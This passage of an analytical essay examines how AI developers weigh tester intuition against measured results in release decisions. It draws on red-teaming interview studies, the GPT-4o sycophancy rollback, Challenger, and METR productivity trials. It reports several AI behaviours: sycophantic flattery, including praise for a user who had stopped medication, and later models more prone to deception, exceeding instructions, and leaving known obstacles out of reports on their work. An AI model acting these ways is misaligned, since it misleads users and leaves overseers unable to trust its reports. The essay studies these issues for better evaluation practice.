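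Under time pressure, the developers later began applying the criteria themselves because they thought they had a fair sense of how the experts would do it. They may have been right, since people pick up standards by working alongside those who hold them. But the developers relied on their own judgment that they had learned enough. They could have checked by ranking new answers separately from the experts and comparing the results.

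### Red teamers and their managers

Two red teamers can both report that a model held up well and mean different things. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Twenty of them saw the work as a search through an endless space of possible prompts, so they cared about how much of that space they covered and how often an attack succeeded. The other two saw it as sorting answers into harmful and harmless, using labels fixed in advance. Nineteen of the 22 tested only single prompts, not longer conversations. A red teamer's verdict therefore means little unless the record states what the person was looking for and how.

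*Organization Matters* (2025) covers the pressures around a release more directly, drawing on interviews with 17 people involved in red teaming in China, including company testers, outside contractors and academics. Eleven said that red teaming started only after developers had built the software, when serious findings are expensive to act on. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of testing his boss hinted that they should let the "blue team", the defenders, win.

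Another contractor's team got into the back end of an AI weather prediction system and paused its sensors. Managers ordered the team to stop the attacks, and the defenders could not fix the flaw. A report on such a test could describe every listed attack accurately and still give the wrong impression, because the testing stopped when the attacks began to succeed.

Rules could also narrow the testing. One expert received a government list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. This procedure is easy to document and check, but it misses harms that are not on the list. One participant thought familiarity had a similar effect inside companies, because testers who know how colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs where the training leads them to expect some, and become less inventive.

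These participants worked on products such as shopping and social media tools, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year, so testers at frontier developers may not face the same pressure. Their accounts still suggest asking testers why a test ended and who ended it, because a list of findings would not include this.

### How Anthropic's staff form a view of Claude

The largest published study of staff opinion inside a frontier developer is about productivity. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analyzed 200,000 records of their work with Claude Code, its programming tool. On average, respondents said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and were 50% more productive with it. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. The figures are out of date because the best models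 then were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The study's account of how people came to trust the model is still useful.

Staff gave Claude tasks that were boring, self-contained or unimportant, and especially tasks whose results they could easily "sniff-check". They handled strategy, design and anything that called for "taste" themselves. Many began with simple requests and moved on to harder ones as their trust grew. One engineer compared this to his use of Google Maps. He had first used it only for unfamiliar routes, but now followed it even on his daily commute because he trusted it to account for all the options.

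This habit makes daily use weaker evidence about a capability threshold. Whether a model can replace a senior researcher depends largely on the work that these employees kept for themselves, where they had the least experience of the model. They might underrate a model because they had never asked it to do that work, or overrate it after they stopped checking its answers closely. Staff described the boundary of what they would delegate as a "moving target" that they revised as models improved. These revisions limit underrating, but they may come late. A developer could reduce both errors by occasionally giving the model tasks that staff would normally keep and having someone check the results thoroughly.

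In the interviews, Anthropic also found a slower danger, which it calls the "paradox of supervision". Employees need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by relying on it. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of idea a talented junior engineer might have. Recognizing the danger took experience, which some colleagues worried they were no longer building. Others were unconcerned. The study did not test employees' skills.

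Anthropic could compare some of what its staff said with what they did. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. This fits with the staff's reports of growing trust but does not show that the trust was justified.

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* was not anonymous, and its first item is the respondent's name. Anthropic acknowledged that employees may have exaggerated Claude's benefits and that people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part. In a survey about whether a model is too dangerous to release, the same wish to please their employer would probably lead employees to understate its capabilities, since that is the convenient answer. Analysts therefore can't correct for loyalty to an employer by always adjusting answers in the same direction.

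### Who agrees to talk

Most of this literature is about product teams deciding whether a chatbot or writing tool works well enough. The red teaming studies drew mainly on students, academics and people testing commercial products. Very little of the literature concerns safety decisions at frontier developers, and none of these studies follows a release decision from inside one.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with relevant practitioners, including at least eleven current or former researchers at frontier companies. The interviews covered deployment decisions in general terms, but were mainly about how AI might automate research, not how anyone had judged a particular model. METR has also interviewed Anthropic staff as part of an outside assessment.

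Researchers have limited access to practitioners in industry. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 and only three accepted, while 15 of their 22 participants were PhD students. They chose interviews partly because red teaming in companies often takes place in confidential settings that outside observers can't enter. An employer that grants access can choose whom researchers meet and what they see. People bound by confidentiality agreements may be able to describe a method but not the incident that convinced them, which is often what an outsider would need. Both red teaming studies offered participants anonymity, which protects them from embarrassment but doesn't release them from such agreements.

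Interviews also rely on memory, and people asked about a past decision tend to describe it as neater than it was. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues tried to limit this by basing their questions on datasets and papers that participants had published. That helps with choices that are visible in the finished work, but not with doubts and abandoned attempts that were left out of it. Diane Vaughan, in her study of NASA, could compare later accounts with documents from the time, which outsiders studying AI companies can seldom do.

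### Skills that people cannot report

Even a candid expert with a perfect memory might not be able to say where they learned a skill. Sociologists of the early 1970s often used questionnaires to trace how ideas spread among scientists. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, objected that questionnaires work only for knowledge people can put into words. He argued that learning a skill is like learning a language, and that people cannot list where they got it.

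Collins therefore studied the TEA laser, the high-pressure gas laser that laboratories could not copy from papers alone, because it was clear whether one worked. A Canadian defense laboratory had first operated one in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. Collins set out to interview people in every laboratory in his study, and physical differences between their lasers let him ask more exact questions about what each laboratory had learned from whom.

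The laser was neither large nor very expensive. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days. But other laboratories would still have needed personal contact with the builders even if the builders had written more carefully, because the builders were not aware of everything they did that mattered.

Collins later reported a longer delay in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). A group at Moscow State University had measured how long a small sapphire cylinder keeps vibrating after someone sets it ringing. Western laboratories could not match the result for about twenty years, until the summer of 1999. Part of the skill was supporting the crystal so that the support absorbed no energy. Collins attributed the delay only partly to missing tacit knowledge, and also examined how scientists come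 to trust one another's results.

An outside reviewer of an AI company could be in the same position as those laboratories, unable to reproduce a judgment even from complete and honest documents. But the comparison supports the company less than it may seem to. A working laser proved that its builders had the skill they could not describe. There is no comparable proof for an employee's conclusion that a model is far from replacing researchers, so an employee who cannot explain that conclusion could have deep expertise or none.

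Nuclear weapon designers are a closer parallel, because they too had to judge dangerous technology with limited tests. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers from Los Alamos and Livermore, the two main American design laboratories. The designers' recollections suggested that the work depends heavily on personal knowledge that equations and diagrams do not contain. An article in The Independent compared this with laboratory science, where even experienced scientists sometimes need face-to-face instruction or long trial and error. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and nobody trained successors, the world would in a qualified sense "uninvent" nuclear weapons, and later designers would have to repeat much of the original work.

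The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so the laboratories had to vouch for aging weapons without it. While testing was still allowed, Livermore had argued that it could not be sure of old weapons without tests, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer, publicly disagreed and told Congress that experienced designers could vouch for the weapons if the country also remanufactured them.

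Both sides had expertise, but Livermore also had an interest in the answer because tests were its main product. Designers likewise have a reason to believe that no document could replace them. MacKenzie and Spinardi did not rely only on the designers' word. They also drew on the historical record of how nuclear weapons were developed and spread. The designers had also formed their judgment over decades of real explosions, in which they could predict what a weapon would do and then find out, an advantage AI staff lack when they assess catastrophic risk.

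## Case histories in which measured results outweighed experts' unmeasured concerns

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, although some of its expert testers had said that the new version "felt" slightly off. The update had scored well on tests, and the users who tried it early liked it. OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company later said that launching it had been the wrong call.

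### How the update passed its checks

OpenAI explained in a short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had been trying to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive. The company trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Its early explanation was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favor agreeable answers.

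Engineers made many versions and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees with colleagues at The New York Times. The winner had the internal name HH. OpenAI had four kinds of check for a version like this:

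- Offline evaluations score answers to fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as math, coding and personality.
- In the vibe checks, staff compare the model's behavior with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. For the most advanced models they also include red teaming and tests for dangerous abilities.
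- In A/B tests, a small number of users get the new version, and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of other users.

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec included an instruction to avoid it. Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, so the problem was already known and measurable.

The A/B result was also weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and the trial's measures included those ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and the trial. Of the four checks, only the testers' impressions were likely to catch this, because the testers were asking whether the model behaved as it should, not whether people liked it.

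OpenAI considered holding back a ChatGPT update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but decided to launch it. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), when one user wrote that he had stopped taking his medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered that it was proud of him for speaking his truth. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

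Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about how companies train language models, is sympathetic to the people who made the decision. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), he estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, most of them good, and says researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. He also points out that models often feel odd. Many programmers thought Claude 3.7 was worse than its predecessor because of its strange habits, but those problems were minor. A tester who blocked every model that felt odd would block a lot of acceptable ones.

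### What the testers had said

According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. If so, their warning that the model felt "slightly off" was hard to act on, because engineers could not tell from it what to look for, and executives could not tell how bad the harm could be.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a different account. A member of Model Behavior, the team that ran the vibe check, told them that HH had felt off. The reporters write that it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts may be compatible if the team discussed the problem on Slack but nobody recorded it as a formal finding. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk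 of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

The two cases call for different remedies. If the testers were vague, the company should have asked them for examples, such as the ten conversations that bothered them most. But if they named the problem and the decision makers never heard, or heard and went ahead, a better form for testers would have changed little. Georgetown Law asked which internal reports from expert testers existed and who had approved the launch. It also noted that, as of July 2025, OpenAI had not arranged independent verification of its fixes. A dated note from each tester, written before the launch decision, would show what they had said.

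The vibe check may also have missed sycophancy that the testers were already used to. They noticed that HH was more flattering than GG, the late-March version that OpenAI restored, but GG was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in a post that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering.

### Whether OpenAI has blocked a launch since

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as possible reasons to stop a launch, and to block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests looked good.

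OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company's own researchers had voiced concerns about the model, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). It had also scored poorly on alignment tests, as Jackson reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026). It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Because the test results supported the researchers' concerns, staff judgment may not have been the only reason for the delay.

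In May 2025 OpenAI said it used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches, but sixteen months later poor results on such tests helped stop a launch. The harder part of OpenAI's promise is to hold back a model that scores well but that testers dislike. OpenAI does not appear to have reported doing that, though it may have done so without announcing it, since versions dropped during testing rarely make the news.

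A known behavior problem does not always stop a release. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI promised to consider such problems as grounds for blocking a release, so it can still decide that one is tolerable.

OpenAI built the test for sycophancy that it had lacked. On a scale where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o model scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, according to the system card passage quoted in *GPT-5s are alive*. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users. In October 2025 the company added a test set on emotional reliance, described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*. Turning a hunch into a test is useful because the next team can check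 for the same problem without having the same hunch, but it doesn't help with faults that nobody has thought to measure.

### The Challenger teleconference

Engineers lost a similar argument, with far worse consequences, before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of January 27, 1986, Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. Its engineers feared that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would be too stiff in the cold to seal them in the first moments after ignition. On the coldest earlier launch, with the O-rings at 53°F, hot gas had blown past a seal and left soot behind. Thiokol recommended not launching below that temperature, and it expected the O-rings to be about 20 degrees colder in the morning.

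Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center were not convinced, because gas had also blown past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so the two cases did not show that cold was to blame. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, replied that the cold flight had left much more soot, and that it was much blacker. He could not quantify his concern when pressed, but said that the cold was "away from goodness".

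Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk privately. During the break, a senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided without the engineers to recommend a launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by former secretary of state William Rogers, concluded in its 1986 report that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Boisjoly testified that the engineers had been asked to prove the launch unsafe, although contractors normally had to prove that a launch was safe. Lund likewise said they had looked for a way to prove that the motor would not work and couldn't find one.

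OpenAI's testers faced the same burden of proof in a milder form. In both cases the launch would go ahead unless somebody made a strong case against it, and the people with doubts had only a qualitative observation. The color of soot is a valid observation, but it carried little weight that night against a request for numbers.

### Numbers the engineers could have given

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, wrote in his appendix to its report that estimates within NASA of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the very low ones. Feynman observed that at a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

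NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost the shuttle on two of them. The engineers' figure implies between one and two losses over 135 flights, while the managers' figure implies about 0.001. The comparison is rough because NASA redesigned the boosters after 1986, but the two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, so the engineers' was almost certainly closer.

In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), Feynman describes asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would ruin a flight. The engineers' answers were about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, then said 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed him. The exercise took a few minutes and revealed a disagreement that years of flight reviews had not. Nobody asked for such estimates in the teleconference before the Challenger launch. Boisjoly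 could not calculate how much worse a seal would perform in the cold, but he might have been able to say whether he thought the chance of disaster was nearer 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000.

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), the statistician Edward Tufte blamed the engineers' presentation. None of the 13 charts that Thiokol had faxed to NASA plotted damage against temperature for every flight, and he thought that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing one that did. The charts concentrated on flights with problems and left out the undamaged ones, nearly all of which had flown in warm weather. The commission had already compared damage with temperature across all the flights. Of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, three had O-ring damage, while all four colder flights did. If the seven damaged flights had been distributed at random among the 24, the chance that they would include the four coldest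 would be about 1 in 300.

In *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002), Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues objected that Tufte's chart mixed two kinds of temperature by comparing past O-ring temperatures with a forecast air temperature. They also objected that he combined different kinds of damage into one index, when the engineers were worried specifically about gas blowing past the seals. Finally, they pointed out that on that night the engineers did not have the temperatures for all the flights, although Boisjoly had asked for such data before. Boisjoly was defending his own work, but the last point is hard to rebut. Tufte was right that the full history looked alarming, but the engineers could hardly have assembled it in an evening, so the people responsible for the boosters should have been keeping it all along.

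The engineers had measured how cold affects the O-rings. In laboratory tests, an O-ring at 75°F took 2.4 seconds to spring back against a surface that had moved away from it, while at 50°F it had not done so after ten minutes. Their concern was therefore more than a hunch, but NASA wanted data on how boosters fail in the cold.

### Accepted routine

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that managers had largely followed the rules, and she doubts that they had simply overruled people who knew better. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When inspectors found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers studied it, concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and recommended that flights continue. They did the same when the damage recurred, sometimes in worse forms, and every safe landing seemed to confirm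 their judgment. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat repeated departures from its original expectations as normal.

Thiokol's engineers had taken part in that process. By January 1986 they were asking NASA to treat as unacceptable a problem that their own company had repeatedly called acceptable, and both sides regarded the evidence as incomplete. Vaughan thought the engineers shared their managers' belief that a technical argument needed numbers, so they had little to say once they had no more numbers to present.

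Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than the commission's. It explains the private vote less well, because an executive who tells an engineer to stop thinking like an engineer is applying pressure. Boisjoly also had not grown used to the danger, since he had warned his management in a memo the previous July that a failed joint could cost lives. Readers can accept Vaughan's explanation of the routine decisions before the launch and still accept the commission's explanation of the last half hour.

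For AI developers, the routine is the more worrying part. It can develop without bad intent when developers habitually judge each new model against an accepted predecessor. OpenAI relied on such a predecessor when it returned to GG, an earlier model version.

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 complicates the lesson. A piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's wing during launch, and engineers asked for images of the damage while it was in orbit. Managers did not pursue the requests, partly because foam had hit shuttles before and NASA had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the engineers had again had to prove that the situation was unsafe. But a computer model had predicted damage deeper than the heat-resistant tiles were thick. Engineers discounted that result because they believed the model overestimated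 damage and it had been built from tests with far smaller pieces of debris. A rule of trusting experts over numbers would not have helped in that instance, because it was expert judgment that led the engineers to discount an alarming calculation.

### Why disasters cannot show that hunches deserve a veto

Investigators choose these cases because something went wrong. They then search the records for warnings, and in a large organization they usually find some. These warnings show that people sometimes notice trouble that the tests miss, but we can't learn from them how often people are just as uneasy about something harmless, because nobody sets up a commission to study a launch that went well despite an engineer's doubts.

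Suppose a company prepares 100 updates, of which 5 are harmful. Its testers flag 80% of the harmful updates, but also 20% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless | 19 | 76 | 95 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The testers raise 23 flags and are right about 4 of them, or 17%. A company that gave them a veto would block almost five harmless updates for every harmful one. Someone who studied only the five harmful updates would see that the testers had caught four, and would wonder why management ignored them.

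Yet the flags are useful. An update has a 5% chance of being harmful before anyone tests it, a 17% chance if someone flags it, and about a 1% chance if nobody does. Whether 17% is enough to stop a launch depends on the stakes. A veto is justified if releasing a harmful update is more than about 4.75 times as bad as holding back a harmless one (19 divided by 4). For a shuttle with seven people aboard, or a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the potential harm is so much worse than a delay that even a much less reliable flag would justify waiting. The case for a veto is less clear for a change to a chatbot's personality that the company can reverse in a day, although some people can be badly hurt in that time.

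Besides launching or blocking an update, companies can spend a few days investigating a flag. In the example, this would mean 23 short investigations, after which most of the harmless updates would go ahead. In April 2025, OpenAI could have asked its testers for their worst transcripts and run a simple test for flattery on HH and the version before it. Either would have taken less effort than a rollback. Thiokol's engineers were asking for something similar, since waiting for a warmer day would only have delayed NASA's launch.

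### A log of flags and outcomes

The percentages in the example are invented because no developer appears to have published the real ones. To calculate them, a company would have to log every update, including those that nobody worried about. Before seeing the scores or hearing what colleagues thought, each tester would record whether they flagged the update, any specific concern, and a probability of harm. The company would then add the test results and its decision to the log. Some months later, people who had not seen the flags would judge whether the update had been harmful, using a definition written in advance.

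The company could use those entries to calculate how many updates were harmful, how many of those the testers caught, and how often they raised a false alarm. It would also learn whether testers were right more often when they flagged a specific complaint than when they had only a vague feeling, which the two accounts of the GPT-4o testers leave open.

The main difficulty in measuring how well testers catch harmful updates is that such updates are rare. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. At that pace, 100 updates would take 20 years. If five of those were harmful and testers caught four, the true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. A company could learn faster by logging the many internal candidates that never reach the public. It could also slip in versions with a known fault, such as a model trained to flatter, and see who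 notices. Testers who know that some versions contain planted faults may look harder than usual, so this would probably overstate the detection rate somewhat.

If the company blocks every update its testers flag, nobody sees what those updates would have done, so the company can't learn how many of the flags were false alarms. To find out, it would need to keep studying at least some of the blocked versions, with new tests or, where the possible harm is mild, with a small group of informed volunteers.

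The company would also have to correct old entries in the log. In the first days after the rollback, it would have logged GG as the safe version.

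## When expert intuition can be trusted, and whether AI assessment qualifies

Until a company has kept such a log for years, it can judge its testers only indirectly, by asking whether they have had the chance to become good at the job. In the best-known account of what gives people that chance, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that a professional's intuition deserves trust if the work offers regular cues to what is going on and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. The person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition deserves trust.

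### Firefighters and officer candidates

The two men came from opposed traditions. Klein had studied the commanders of firefighting companies and found that they usually thought of only one option before acting, not the two he had expected them to compare. They recognized the kind of fire they were facing, imagined carrying out the action that came to mind, and changed it or considered another if it seemed likely to fail. Chess masters also rely on recognition, and researchers estimate that they know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight. Most people do something similar when they can tell from a friend's voice on the phone that the friend is tired.

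Kahneman started from his own failure as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do in combat. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about later candidates. He called this the illusion of validity. People often feel confident because their evidence fits together well, which can happen even when the evidence is weak.

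Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree but found that they had mostly been studying different kinds of work. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, and a commander who has seen many fires can learn to read it. Nobody can learn to pick stocks from public information, because the price already reflects that information. Cues can be useful without making the outcome certain. Poker players lose many hands, but with practice they get better at finding favorable bets.

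Kahneman and Klein also drew on a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted professions by how well their experts performed:

- Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors, among others.
- He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.
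- Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for instance, may judge unpaid invoices well and signs of fraud much less well.

Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, and they think this is the rule. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but develops only under certain conditions. The question of whether AI company staff are experts is therefore too broad. Shanteau also found that experts do better when the thing they judge stays the same, and AI developers replace their models every few months. Personnel selectors are an uncomfortable comparison, because deciding whether a model could do a researcher's job is much like deciding whether an applicant could.

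### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

In some jobs, experts get plenty of feedback, but it misleads them. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York physician who was famous in the early 20th century for detecting typhoid by feeling patients' tongues before other symptoms appeared. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease, and every new case seemed to confirm his skill.

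Hogarth and colleagues call a learning environment "kind" if the situations in which people learn match those in which they later use what they learned, apart from random differences. They call it "wicked" if the two differ systematically. For example, suppose a manager hires only applicants who do well on a test. The manager never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed, and if the new employees also get excellent mentors, the test will seem to predict performance better than it does.

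Several of these traps could affect AI developers:

- A company that releases a model with strong safeguards and sees no attacks has learned about the model and the safeguards together. It may wrongly conclude that the model was harmless by itself.
- Managers notice when an employee falls short but seldom see how much more the employee could have done. Staff who keep the hardest work for themselves, as Anthropic's did in 2025, have the same difficulty with a model.
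- People who have had a bad experience with something tend to avoid it and so never find out that it has improved. An engineer whose model botched a research plan in the spring may not ask its successor for one in the fall.

All three would make a model look less capable or less dangerous than it is. More experience doesn't correct such errors if it keeps leaving out the same cases.

### Formulas and clinicians

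Kahneman's skepticism owed much to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the experts had. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish these two methods by how they combine information. In the clinical method, a person thinks the case over, perhaps discussing it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer.

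*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, is the largest comparison. It found that mechanical predictions about health and behavior were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. By Kahneman and Klein's count, 63 of the 136 studies favored mechanical prediction, 65 found no real difference, and 8 favored the clinicians.

Expert judgment can be unreliable partly because people are inconsistent. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality test results whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted an equation to each clinician's decisions and tried it on new cases. The equation was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, even though it was based only on that clinician's decisions. It did better because it always gave the same answer for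 the same test results.

An executive who weighs test scores, red teamers' ratings and staff opinion before deciding about a model is using the clinical method. Replacing that judgment with a formula would require a reliable measure of the outcome, many similar past cases, and conditions stable enough to keep the formula from going out of date. AI catastrophes offer none of these. Meehl's tradition therefore gives good reason to doubt the executive's judgment without supplying a formula to replace it. A developer could still gain some consistency by writing down, before the results come in, how much weight to give each kind of evidence. Even if a written rule is only as accurate as an executive's impression, as in the 65 ties, outsiders can check it more easily.

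### Tone and code

The conditions for good intuition about AI models are best for behavior that testers see every day. Every reply contains cues to a model's tone, and testers have been reading other people's tone all their lives. Much of this experience also carries over to new versions of a model, because someone who knows the old version well can notice what has changed. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognize an abnormal situation as a mark of real expertise. The GPT-4o testers who thought the update felt slightly off were using that ability.

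Testers get much better feedback on whether a model's tone is odd than on whether the odd tone matters. A tester can find out the same day whether colleagues notice it too, but will learn whether it hurts anyone only after release, if ever. Users' ratings may be misleading in the meantime, as they were with GPT-4o. A developer should therefore give more weight to a tester's report that something has changed than to the same tester's opinion that the change is harmless.

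Feedback on code is faster and clearer. Programmers find out within minutes if a program doesn't run, and a colleague's review may catch subtler mistakes within days. Poor design can take months to cause trouble, and by then the company may have replaced the model that wrote the code. A list of one model's weaknesses soon goes out of date, although knowledge of how software breaks remains useful with every new model.

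Testers also get little practice with each model. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities before release using five tasks, with ten business days of access. That may be enough time to notice a common mistake but not a rare one. If a model does something alarming in one session out of 1,000, a tester who runs 200 sessions has about an 18% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Help toward a biological weapon

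An experienced virologist can often tell from past failed experiments that a step in a laboratory protocol will not work. This knowledge applies equally well whichever model wrote the protocol. But the threshold for known weapons concerns people with little training, and few researchers have had much reason to learn what such people would do with a model's advice.

Specialists almost never get feedback on the final outcome, because real attempts are very rare and years without an attack would prove little. When they rate how much a model helps, they therefore combine a judgment they have trained for with one they have not, and their justified confidence about the biology may make them too confident about the second judgment.

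Developers could use safe substitutes to supply some of the missing feedback. For example, before graders score an uplift trial, each red teamer could predict how many critical failures the participants will make with each model. The results would arrive soon enough for the red teamers to learn from them, and after several models the company would know whose predictions had been accurate. Repeated failure would be a good reason to give a red teamer's ratings less weight, though success would not prove that they can foresee an attack.

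### Speeding up AI research

Staff at an AI company use models for AI research, but this experience alone doesn't show them whether a model speeds that research up. An engineer knows that a task took three hours with the model, but not how long it would have taken without it. The next task will be different, so measuring the model's effect requires an experiment.

METR ran a randomized trial in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 participating developers had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each of 246 tasks, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor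 with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

| | Effect of AI on the time tasks took |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before starting | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterward | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

Months of using the tools had barely changed the developers' mistaken belief that AI sped up their work, when it actually slowed them down. Yet the same developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not (1 would be a perfect correlation). Kahneman and Klein's conditions would explain the difference, because the developers had years of feedback on how long tasks take but had never seen the same task done both with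 and without AI.

They may also have mistaken ease for speed. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting the model, waiting for it and reviewing its output. Some said that working with AI took less effort. Kahneman has argued that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. It is easier to judge whether a task felt like less work than whether it would have taken longer without AI, but the trial did not test this explanation.

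The evidence for the measured slowdown has clear limits. The developers knew their large, mature projects extremely well, so the AI could help them less, and they recorded their own times. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, assumed that results vary between studies as much as they do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, the probability of a slowdown was only 66% to 79%, and the trial was compatible with large speedups as well as large slowdowns.

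These objections matter more for claims about AI tools in general than for claims about how well developers judge their own productivity, because the estimates and the measurements covered the same people and the same work. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the developers, who believed they had saved 20% of their time, were off by 22 percentage points.

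### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

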